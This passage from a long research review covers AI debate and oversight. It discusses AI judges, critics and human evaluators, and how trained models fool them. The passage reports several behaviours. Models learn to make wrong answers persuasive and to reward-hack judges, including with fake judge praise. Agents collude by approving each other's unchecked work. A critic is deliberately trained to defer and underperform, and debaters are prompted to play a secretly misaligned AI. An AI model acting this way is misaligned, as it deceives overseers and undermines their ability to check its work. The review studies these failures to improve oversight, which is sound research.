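The weaker critic also calculated 6, so it found no error there. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critic calculated 4 and claimed to have found a counterexample, which brought the judge's estimate down to zero. Arcadia Alignment present this as a successful calculation, but the true average is 5. The walker takes one step to the first end point, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other. The stronger critic was right that the formula was wrong,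 but its own number was wrong too. If debate were scored on accuracy alone, this would count as a success because the judge rejected a wrong solution.

#### What selection can predict

A fixed critic looked sufficient with best-of-N, whereas it did not in DeepMind's preliminary training runs. The two groups used different tasks and judges, but the difference may also arise because best-of-N selects an answer separately for each question and never updates the model. A trick found on one problem therefore can't carry over to the others.

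Arcadia Alignment regard success in their test as necessary but not sufficient for success in training, so failure is more informative than success. If a judge becomes less accurate when a proposer picks from ten samples, longer optimization will probably not restore its accuracy. Continued accuracy shows only that mild optimization pressure is safe.

#### Evolving the debaters' instructions

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) also kept the weights fixed but let the debaters' instructions evolve. They started with 35 short prompts in seven styles, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. Debaters using these prompts competed in debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. In each of 20 generations, the researchers discarded half the prompts in each style and had a model write variations on the rest.

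They ran this process with two goals. Under persuasion, a prompt survived by winning debates, whichever answer it defended. Under truth, prompts worked in pairs and survived by helping the judge find the right answer. The researchers then compared the generalization gap:

gap = judge's accuracy on training questions − judge's accuracy on new questions

Persuasion had the lower gap in ten of the twelve combinations of model size and number of training questions. The difference was largest, at 13.94 percentage points, for the smallest model (7 billion parameters) with three training questions, where the gap was 11.67 points under truth and −2.27 under persuasion.

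A smaller gap between scores on training questions and new ones doesn't mean higher accuracy. Suppose one set of prompts scores 85% on training questions and 75% on new ones, and another scores 68% and 70%. The second set has a gap of −2 points instead of 10, but it is 5 points less accurate on new questions. Reedi and colleagues also report that prompts optimized for persuasion were often at least as accurate on new questions as prompts optimized for truth, which is a more modest finding than the smaller gap but a more useful one.

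The small gap may be largely a result of the design. Selection for persuasion never uses the correct answers to the training questions, so it has no direct way to raise accuracy on those questions specifically. Selection for truth does use them, and with three questions, one lucky verdict adds 33 percentage points. DeepMind's baseline also had a small gap between training and new problems while it was hacking the judge.

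With the 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions, evolved prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions (a correlation of 0.89). The calculation included prompts that the researchers deliberately kept bad, which may explain some of the correlation. In a run with 100 questions, rational prompts led for most of the evolution, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations.

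### Judges that share the persuader's mistakes

Elasky and colleagues always used judges from the same company as the debaters, and usually from the same model family. A judge may follow a related model's arguments more easily, but it may also miss the same errors that model does.

Pavlíček and colleagues summarize evidence that models often make the same mistakes. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes are more similar to the judge's own. The effect was larger for small judges, and models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. These comparisons used independent answers to the same questions, so they don't directly show how a judge treats an argument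 written to persuade it.

Simple agreement exaggerates the problem, because two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Pavlíček and colleagues correct for this with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is the share their accuracies alone would produce. If two models are each right 80% of the time, the expected share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An observed share of 0.90 gives a κ of about 0.69. If their errors were unrelated, κ would be about 0.

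#### Using a different family

The obvious remedy is to use a judge from another model family. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this in a fact-checking procedure where two roles propose quotations for and against a claim. A program checks that the quotations are genuine, and an auditor decides what each one establishes without knowing which side it was meant to support.

When Qwen models proposed the quotations, 79% of the verdicts were correct with a Qwen auditor and 77% with a Gemma auditor from Google. Switching to Gemma also didn't make the errors more independent of a single Qwen judge's errors. With 300 claims, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about six percentage points or more in overall accuracy, so a small benefit is still possible. No one was trying to fool the auditor, so the test doesn't show what would happen if models were trained to persuade it.

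*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with the model as its own judge. The judge accepted 72% of answers before training and 94% after, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 0.31 to 0.06. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, a gap that small gives training almost no signal favoring right answers.

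The model also fooled judges from other families. After training, judges from three families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. The model had never trained against the other two families, so it had found weaknesses that they shared with its own judge. The effect was weaker when a Llama model trained with itself as judge. Before training, the Llama judge accepted 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for the Qwen judge, so the judge's initial strictness may have mattered more than whether it came from the same family as the model being trained.

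#### Shared opinions

Shared beliefs can also look like an advantage for honesty. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 145 moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models for their opinions several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which each model was consistent. The models then debated both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

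All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers conclude that the judge's own prior beliefs probably played a large part. If the debaters tended to share those beliefs, they would win more often when defending their own opinions, even if they argued no better for them.

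Two other results fit this explanation. When GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. And when the researchers described a judge who disagreed with the model, the model often chose to defend the judge's view instead of its own. A persuader free to choose its answer may therefore give the one the judge already favors, as Sornwanee's theoretical model predicts.

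### Length, order and other biases

Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but favored longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. The bias toward longer answers can do the most damage in training because a persuader controls how much it writes. Kenton and colleagues report that at 150 words, their highest reported word limit, the critic used more emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate. Reedi and colleagues set the same limit for each argument to reduce the length bias. The instructions for writing the arguments still grew, in one style from about 10 words to more than 200, although the longer instructions may simply have been better.

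The order of speeches also affects the verdict. When Carro and colleagues' debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won far more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker can answer everything the first has said, so the advantage may not be purely bias. Elasky and colleagues always showed the judge the critic's speech after the proposer's, so some of their judges' added skepticism could have come from the order. But then the judges would have rejected more correct solutions as well as more wrong ones, and in the successful pairings they didn't reject more correct ones.

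An advantage with the judge is less dangerous in training if every response gets it equally than if a model can increase it. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so if every critic speaks second, the advantage of speaking second largely cancels out. A judge's preference for longer responses doesn't cancel out, because those responses can differ in length.

### Choosing a judge

Before a developer relies on debate, Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the capability of the critic and the judge separately on problems with known answers, then checking whether the judge still works through each problem itself after reading a critique. The judge's final score matters more than how much the critic improves it, so a large improvement is no reason to choose a weak judge. On code, for example, gpt-oss-20B gained nothing from debate partly because it already scored 0.79 without help,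 while Qwen3.5-35B rose from 0.66 to 0.83 with a critic. This comparison is rough because the two judged different models' solutions.

The judge should see all the relevant material unless it is too long for the judge to read, in which case a program should check the quotations, as Radhakrishnan's did. An easy way to test whether the judge is using the evidence is to remove it and count how often the judge still reaches a decision.

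How similar the models are also needs to be measured, because models from different companies may still be alike. The most useful test uses wrong answers that a persuader has already optimized, because judges that disagree about ordinary mistakes may all accept these, as the three model families in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* did. If every available judge accepts the same wrong answers, a panel of them will not help much, and the strictest one may be the better choice.

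The rules of the exchange can partly offset known biases. A word limit removes much of the reward for length, and a judge that reads simultaneous speeches in both orders can't consistently favor whichever comes first or second. Speeches that answer each other can't sensibly be reversed, so the developer has to decide who speaks last. Neither measure protects against a bias that nobody has identified, and the early tests are least likely to reveal a bias that only a trained persuader would find.

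## What human judges do with persuasive arguments

Human judges also have biases and little time, and a model can learn to exploit both. Developers who train on human judgments rarely have a person score each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's ratings and then train the policy on the reward model's scores. Human judges may share the weaknesses that the policy learns to exploit in the reward model.

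### Training on imitated approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems.

They trained the reading model in two ways. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. The programming model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

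People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
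|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the model's errors had become more convincing. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before, using their full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

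The original reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued consistently and supported wrong answers with plausible invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

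#### A later look at the code

Other researchers later examined the training code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to about 482. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86% to 89% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

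The researchers re-ran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, matching the original result. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. After these changes, accuracy rose to more than 70% as the reward increased.

They also tested the newer model and prompts on the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. So the missing text explains why the model could not improve, but the hacking also depended on the older model or its prompts.

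Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design, because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. They also pointed out that popular training software often shortens inputs. But their paper had presented the training as standard practice without mentioning the shortened passages. A developer who wanted a useful model would let it see the full text it has to answer questions about.

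The re-examination leaves several of the original results untested. The researchers did not re-run the training on imitated verdicts, although the reward model used there also lacked the passage. They also did not re-run the programming experiment, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

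They did not repeat the human evaluations either. Those evaluations still show that people with a few minutes to check approve more wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue convincingly, however it learned. They are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. The corrected model still got more than a quarter of its answers wrong, and nobody has tested whether people would catch those errors.

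### When a second side helps

Wen and colleagues' evaluators heard only one side. Earlier experiments had tested whether people judge better when they hear two, with mixed results.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers argued for a right and a wrong answer to each question and chose supporting quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the passage to pick an answer. The quotations made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further. The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so no one had pointed out the flaws in the wrong ones.

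*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the follow-up, added written rebuttals and gave judges five minutes. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the passage and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not statistically significant.

Debate did help in an experiment where the judges could not read the passage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly experienced debaters from New York University to argue and judge. The judges could question the debaters and see short quotations verified by the software. They were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half the time.

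The judges also decided when to stop. Their score was

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

so a judge who gave the right answer an 80% probability would gain from another round only if it raised that probability to at least 83%. A third of the mistakes in debates came from judges who stopped too early, either after one round or just after changing their minds.

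Michael and colleagues attribute 46% of judges' errors in debates to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence. When judges heard from a lone adviser instead, 52% of their errors arose because the adviser obscured the evidence. The researchers expect that with more skillful debaters, missed arguments and evidence will cause fewer errors and obscured evidence will cause more. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than a lone adviser.

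The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but access to evidence probably matters most, as it seems to for AI judges. Michael and colleagues' judges learned about the story only through the debaters, as did the human judges whom debate helped in Khan and colleagues' tests. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look at the passage, and the quotations already pointed them to the relevant parts.

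#### People with strong opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* includes an experiment about Covid, a subject people are more likely to have opinions on than an unfamiliar science fiction story. Half of the 68 participants accepted the scientific consensus on Covid and half doubted it. They judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser.

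Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the lone adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). The adviser still changed many answers, in both directions. When people started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 74.7% of their final answers were right. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49.3% of their final answers were still right.

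### The Buenos Aires experiment

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested people and AI judges on the same debates. The team, based largely at the University of Buenos Aires, wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. They wrote at the same time in each round, so neither could reply to the other until the next round.

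The researchers collected judgments from 507 people in five experiments, along with more than 75,000 judgments from AI models. Each person saw only one debate or one lone adviser.

#### Starting beliefs

The researchers measured people's existing beliefs instead of trying to implant new ones. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built one. The researchers used this choice to separate participants with a correct general belief from those with a mistaken one. The two groups were usually similar in size, and when they weren't, the researchers randomly removed responses from the larger one.

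Participants then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded early research and then gave up because the idea was not viable. The researchers wrote each false statement to fit the mistaken general belief, so someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably choose the false statement in this pair.

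This is why accuracy could start below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, those with the correct general belief chose the right specific statement 61.7% of the time and those with the mistaken belief did so 20% of the time, for an average of 41.3%.

#### Debate and the lone adviser

| | Debate | Lone adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
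| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The debate and the lone adviser corrected similar numbers of people. But the adviser misled 18 of the 41 people who had started with the right answer, while debate misled 4 of 38. In this experiment, an opponent helped mainly by protecting people who were already right. Similarly, in the Covid experiment, people who accepted the scientific consensus changed from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a lone adviser.

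The lone adviser also raised people's confidence more than debate did, but their accuracy did not improve. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to which verdicts to trust.

The debate group started ten points lower than the other group, so it had more mistakes to correct. The difference in final accuracy is about nine points, which could easily be due to chance with groups this small. Among people with a mistaken general belief, debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44.4%, so most still chose the wrong statement.

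The increase from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but it is the largest of three similar results. In two other experiments, people read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 in the other, but neither increase was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so ten points may be a better estimate of the benefit than sixteen.

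#### Other questions and other judges

Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different statement on the same general topic after the debate. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s flight ban might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after. The result was not significantly better than chance, though the researchers think the benefit carried over.

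Combining people's verdicts helped slightly more than debate alone. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate in a chat room made people more confident but barely changed their accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

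### Why AI judges responded differently

The AI judges knew much more at the start. To create judges with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues prompted models to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief, in equal numbers. They also tested the models without an assigned belief. The table shows the five commercial models' accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
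|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant, and all three were improvements. GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with one. Three small open models became less accurate without an assigned belief, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models therefore did not respond consistently to debate, and both improvements and declines are lost in their average.

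The averages also don't show that debate had opposite effects on two judges instructed to hold mistaken beliefs. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. Most participants knew little about the topics, but the models had probably seen the facts in training, so without an assigned belief they had little left to learn. When they were assigned a mistaken belief, their errors came from the prompt rather than from ignorance. This explanation fits the earlier experiments with hidden passages.

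They also suggest, more tentatively, that debate works best when the judge is only moderately weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and the small open models too weak to evaluate its arguments. But people did benefit from debate, even though the researchers presume they were the furthest behind the debaters. A third possibility is that models trained to answer questions directly have had little practice at judging debates.

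The prompts may also explain part of the difference. They included instructions for the models to answer authentically from an assigned point of view, but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept the mistaken belief may have been following the first instruction, which people with mistaken beliefs were not given.

Although people improved more, they were still less accurate than the AI judges. After the main debate experiment, people were right 57.6% of the time, while the least accurate commercial model without an assigned belief was right 78.9% of the time. In the Covid experiment, AI judges that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% after debates, compared with 70.1% for people. But models have an advantage on facts that appear in their training data, and they may lose it on new research questions, where developers most need help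 with judging.

### From AI judges to people

Persuasive skill seems to carry over from AI judges to people more reliably than the benefits of debate do. Wen and colleagues trained their reading model with reward models that never saw the passage, yet its arguments misled people who could read it. El and Zou trained a model on a simulated audience, and its sales pitches also won over human buyers. Kirchner and colleagues' pilot study suggested that errors written to fool a small verifier were harder for people to spot. If a model learns to make wrong answers sound plausible to an AI judge, some of those answers will probably convince people too.

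Some tricks may work only on models. DeepMind's lone proposer learned to produce mathematical solutions that included praise written as if by the judge. A person would probably be suspicious of such praise, but nobody has shown those solutions to people.

Results from AI judges don't reliably predict how much debate will help people. In the Buenos Aires experiment, debate's effect ranged from harmful to helpful depending on which model judged, so a test with one model could have predicted either harm or benefit for people. Results from human judges are also specific to the test conditions, because ninety seconds with a passage, three minutes with an argument and a long exchange with two debaters place different demands on a judge.

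None of these experiments with human judges trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts, so the debaters had not adapted to human weaknesses. The experiments Carro and colleagues cite that did train debaters (by Arnesen, Wells, Kenton and their colleagues) all used AI judges.

Time is one obstacle to training with live human judges. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates at each training step. Participants in the Covid experiment took about 11 minutes per task, and at that rate a single step would take about 94 hours of human judging. Developers would probably collect fewer human verdicts and train a model to imitate them, as in RLHF. The debaters would then be learning to persuade an AI judge again, and people would have to check whether its verdicts still matched their own.

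## Collusion among models that judge or argue with each other

If AI judges and critics do most of the checking, a developer also needs to know whether they will keep objecting to each other's bad work. They could fail to do so in four ways. A critic may go easy on the proposer, or a judge and a persuader may favor each other. Models that interact repeatedly may get into the habit of approving each other's work, even if they followed the rules at first. Two models may also miss the same error without coordinating. This last case isn't collusion, since neither model is protecting the other, but a developer who sees only the verdicts can't tell the difference.

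### What opposed rewards can prevent

Debate training directly rewards a critic for exposing the proposer's errors. Suppose the judge would accept a certain wrong answer 80% of the time if the critic held back, and 30% if the critic explained the error. The critic's expected reward is 0.2 if it holds back and 0.7 if it explains. The two players' rewards always add up to 1, so no agreement between them can give both more. A critic that holds back must be pursuing something other than its reward in that debate.

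This incentive remains when one set of weights plays both roles, as in DeepMind's experiment. The learning algorithm compares each critique with other critiques of the same solution, so the update still favors the critique that explains the error, even though a gain of 0.5 in one role is matched by a loss of 0.5 in the other.

Shared weights are more worrying if the model has goals of its own. In a 2026 essay on how unwanted behavior survives training, Brown, Kirch and colleagues suggest that most of the incentive to collude would come from shared goals, which copies of one model are likely to have. If both copies wanted to keep certain security flaws in a company's code, for example, neither would point them out to the judge. Copies might also coordinate more easily, either by hiding messages in ordinary text or, without any messages, by each reasoning that the other will make the same choice.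 They would first have to realize that they are copies, and their different prompts could still give them different goals.

Brown and colleagues expect opposed rewards to strongly discourage such a pact. A debater that breaks it, even by accident, gains reward, and training reinforces that behavior. But training can't reinforce an objection that no debater ever raises, so the pact could last if no debater breaks it by accident.

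A frozen judge is under no such pressure because it earns no reward, though it may still favor a persuader whose style or mistakes resemble its own. The losing debater would gain by exposing this favoritism, but the same judge would evaluate its objection. The risk of collusion grows if a developer also trains the judge and rewards it jointly with the persuader, for example whenever the two agree, because both then gain when the judge approves. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this by training their verifier on known answers, which penalized it for accepting wrong solutions.

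Opposed rewards don't help much with shared errors either. They reward the critic for finding the proposer's mistakes, but a critic that tends to make the same mistakes won't notice them, and models from different families often do make the same mistakes.

Models need to interact repeatedly to form a habit of approving each other's work. In the debate-training experiments, each debate starts afresh, so a critic can't return a favor from the previous one. Agents that work together for longer often keep a memory of earlier tasks, and researchers have observed the most collusion among these agents.

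### A game that pays for blind approval

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang designed the game in which two agents review each other's work, and Luo and colleagues later used it to train agents not to collude. The agents play ten episodes, with tasks such as analyzing code or searching data. The rules require a work log for acceptance, but the agents can't send their logs because they can exchange only five rounds of messages per episode, with up to 200 characters per message. The logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long.

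The agents grade each other rather than debate, and their rewards are shared instead of opposed. Each agent receives 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is correct, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its own work is correct. The table gives each agent's average reward when both solve 87% of their tasks and neither has seen a log.

| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
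| Agent accepts | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Agent rejects | 10.0 | 2.6 |

Accepting adds 7.4 points for each agent, whatever its partner does. More generally, if the partner is right with probability p, blind acceptance scores 10p on average and rejection scores 10(1 − p), so accepting scores higher whenever p exceeds 1/2.

As the agents get better at their tasks, the incentive to break the rule grows, because an agent that follows it receives a "wrong verdict" message more often.

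Luo and colleagues report that Shi and her co-authors tested ten models, and that agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs. In the runs with Qwen3.6-27B that Luo and colleagues examined, no agent broke the rule in the first episode, more than half had done so by the third, and all had by the sixth.

#### How the habit forms

After each episode, an agent writes a private note about why it earned its reward, and the note stays in its memory. One agent had repeatedly been marked wrong for applying the rule correctly. It wrote that it shouldn't automatically reject when the log was missing. It then accepted, earned points and kept accepting.

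This sequence was typical. In the runs that Shi and her co-authors released, 98 of 100 Qwen agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without evidence. When an agent was still rejecting, it accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a note and 11.4% of the time after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. The notes may record a change that was already under way, so these figures don't prove that the notes caused the acceptances. But Shi and her co-authors found that giving agents less of their interaction history reduced collusion, which is more direct evidence that memory contributes.

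Collusion may also continue after the incentive for it is gone. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Joshua Cahyono in which colluding agents kept accepting unverified work after he removed the incentive and replaced their partners.

The game gives agents an unusually strong incentive to collude. It tells them to maximize their reward while complying with the rule, but these aims conflict in most episodes. Human reviewers would probably collude too if they were punished every time they refused to approve work they hadn't seen. But the incentive can't fully explain the collusion, because all ten models faced it and they responded very differently. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for testing, Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14% of episodes and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85%, although each solved about 85% of its tasks.

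Before training, the Qwen agents in Luo and colleagues' own test gave 26 wrong answers out of 200, and their partners accepted 21 of those 26.

### Why a penalty for bad approvals doesn't settle it

An obvious remedy is to keep rewarding accurate verdicts but punish an agent more heavily for accepting wrong work. Luo and colleagues calculate how large the punishment would have to be. Let accepting earn 1 if the work is right and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, where λ is the extra penalty. Let rejecting earn −1 if the work is right and 1 if it is wrong. The average rewards without the log are

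accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting still pays more as long as

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

When agents are right 87% of the time, the extra penalty for accepting a wrong answer would have to exceed 1.48/0.13, or about 11. The total penalty would then be more than twelve times the reward for accepting a right answer. If the agents improved to 95%, the extra penalty would have to exceed 36, and at 99% it would have to exceed 196.

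A developer would therefore have to know how often the agents are right and keep raising the penalty as they improved. That rate differs between tasks and changes during training. Very large penalties also make learning erratic, because rare errors then account for most of the variation in reward.

### Rewarding the evidence instead

Luo and colleagues removed this dependence by rewarding a verdict according to whether the agent had the evidence for it.

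| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work right | 1 | −1 |
| Log received, work wrong | −1 | 1 |
| Log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns more than accepting at every value of p. When an agent can obtain the log, a correct verdict earns more than refusing to check, so rejecting everything isn't the best strategy. A program, rather than a model, checks whether the log arrived. It splits the log into 50-character pieces and requires at least 99% of them to appear word for word in the partner's messages.

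During training, the agents still saw the original points and "wrong verdict" messages, and only the reward that updated their weights was different. The researchers also gave each step its own reward. A private note, for example, received the reward of the agent's next verdict, so a note that led to an unsupported acceptance became less likely. When an agent solved its own task, it was rewarded for a right answer. Without this last reward, task success was 80.8% after four updates, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

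They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each and tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The last row includes tasks from a second version of the game, described below. The 1.0% is one episode out of 100, and both agents went back to rejecting in the next episode.

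The trained agents still noticed some of the feedback but rarely acted on it. They received more than three times as many "wrong verdict" messages as the untrained agents, because they rejected more often. After such a message, they wrote a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time, compared with 78% before training. When they wrote one, they acted on it 9% of the time, down from 72%.

The improvement did not depend on having a trained partner either. When paired with an untrained agent, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner still did so in 69%. The behavior also held when the researchers reworded the rule and when they halved or doubled the message limit.

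#### What the evidence check covers

An agent that rejects everything because it has seen nothing isn't catching errors. In the restricted game, a rule-following pair can at best report that no check took place. The version in which agents can send their logs is a more useful test. In that version, trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time once the complete log had arrived, about the same as before training. Acceptances without the complete log fell from 47.5% of verdicts to 33.0%, a much smaller improvement than in the restricted game. In almost two thirds of these remaining acceptances, the agent had received at least 90% of the log, or all of it in a slightly different format.

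The method also needs a rule that a program can enforce, such as accepting code only after its tests pass. Luo and colleagues exclude rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess, which leaves out most of what a debate judge does. A program can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but the developer needs a judge to decide whether it supports the conclusion.

### A critic that defers on one subject

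In the verification game, agents learn to approve work from memory. In debate training, by contrast, a critic already inclined to avoid criticizing the proposer might keep doing so despite the reward. Brown, Kirch and colleagues built such a critic in 2026 to test this, as part of a study of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids behavior that training might otherwise reinforce.

In their first experiment, a frozen model answered multiple-choice questions and lied on half of them. The critic, Llama 3.1 8B, only had to agree or disagree. The researchers first fine-tuned the critic to defer to the frozen model on health questions but judge other subjects normally. They used only questions that the critic could answer correctly on its own, so it could have recognized the lies. After this fine-tuning, it caught 8% of the lies on new health questions, compared with 56% for the original model.

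The researchers then trained the critic with rewards for correct verdicts. The judges differed only in how they treated a critic that agreed with a lie about health. A judge of strength c gave such a critic no reward with probability c and full reward otherwise. The researchers tried c values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Disagreeing with a lie always earned 1 and agreeing earned 1 − c on average, so honesty earned more under every judge, but only 0.1 more under the weakest.

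Even under the perfect judge, the critic recovered slowly. By the end of training it caught about 74% of health lies and was still improving, while a critic without the special preparation had leveled off near 90% much earlier. The gap between the two critics grew steadily as the judge became weaker.

This fits Rad and colleagues' analysis, in which learning depends on the gap between the rewards for right and wrong behavior. Here that gap is c. A small positive gap should delay recovery without preventing it, though a developer with a limited training budget might not see the difference. Lowering c also makes the reward noisier, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the smaller gap.

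They also tried two language models as judges. The critic recovered slightly less than it did with artificial judges that caught lies equally often. This may be because the artificial judges' mistakes were random, while a language model may miss the same lies every time. The critic would then have a fixed set of questions on which it was never penalized for deferring. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it describes how shared errors could sustain a critic's habit of deferring without any coordination between critic and judge.

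### Debaters with instructions to fail together

The second experiment trained both debaters. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B to give wrong answers with convincing reasoning on every subject, then used debate training to restore its accuracy. Throughout this training, the prompts told both debaters to answer normally on most questions but to choose option A on every health question, whatever the right answer was. Some versions gave this as a plain instruction, and others asked the model to play a secretly misaligned AI.

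A proposer and a critic each stated an answer and could change it in later rounds. The judge was either a program with the correct answers or a Qwen model. Whatever one debater gained, the other lost. About 14% of the training questions were about health.

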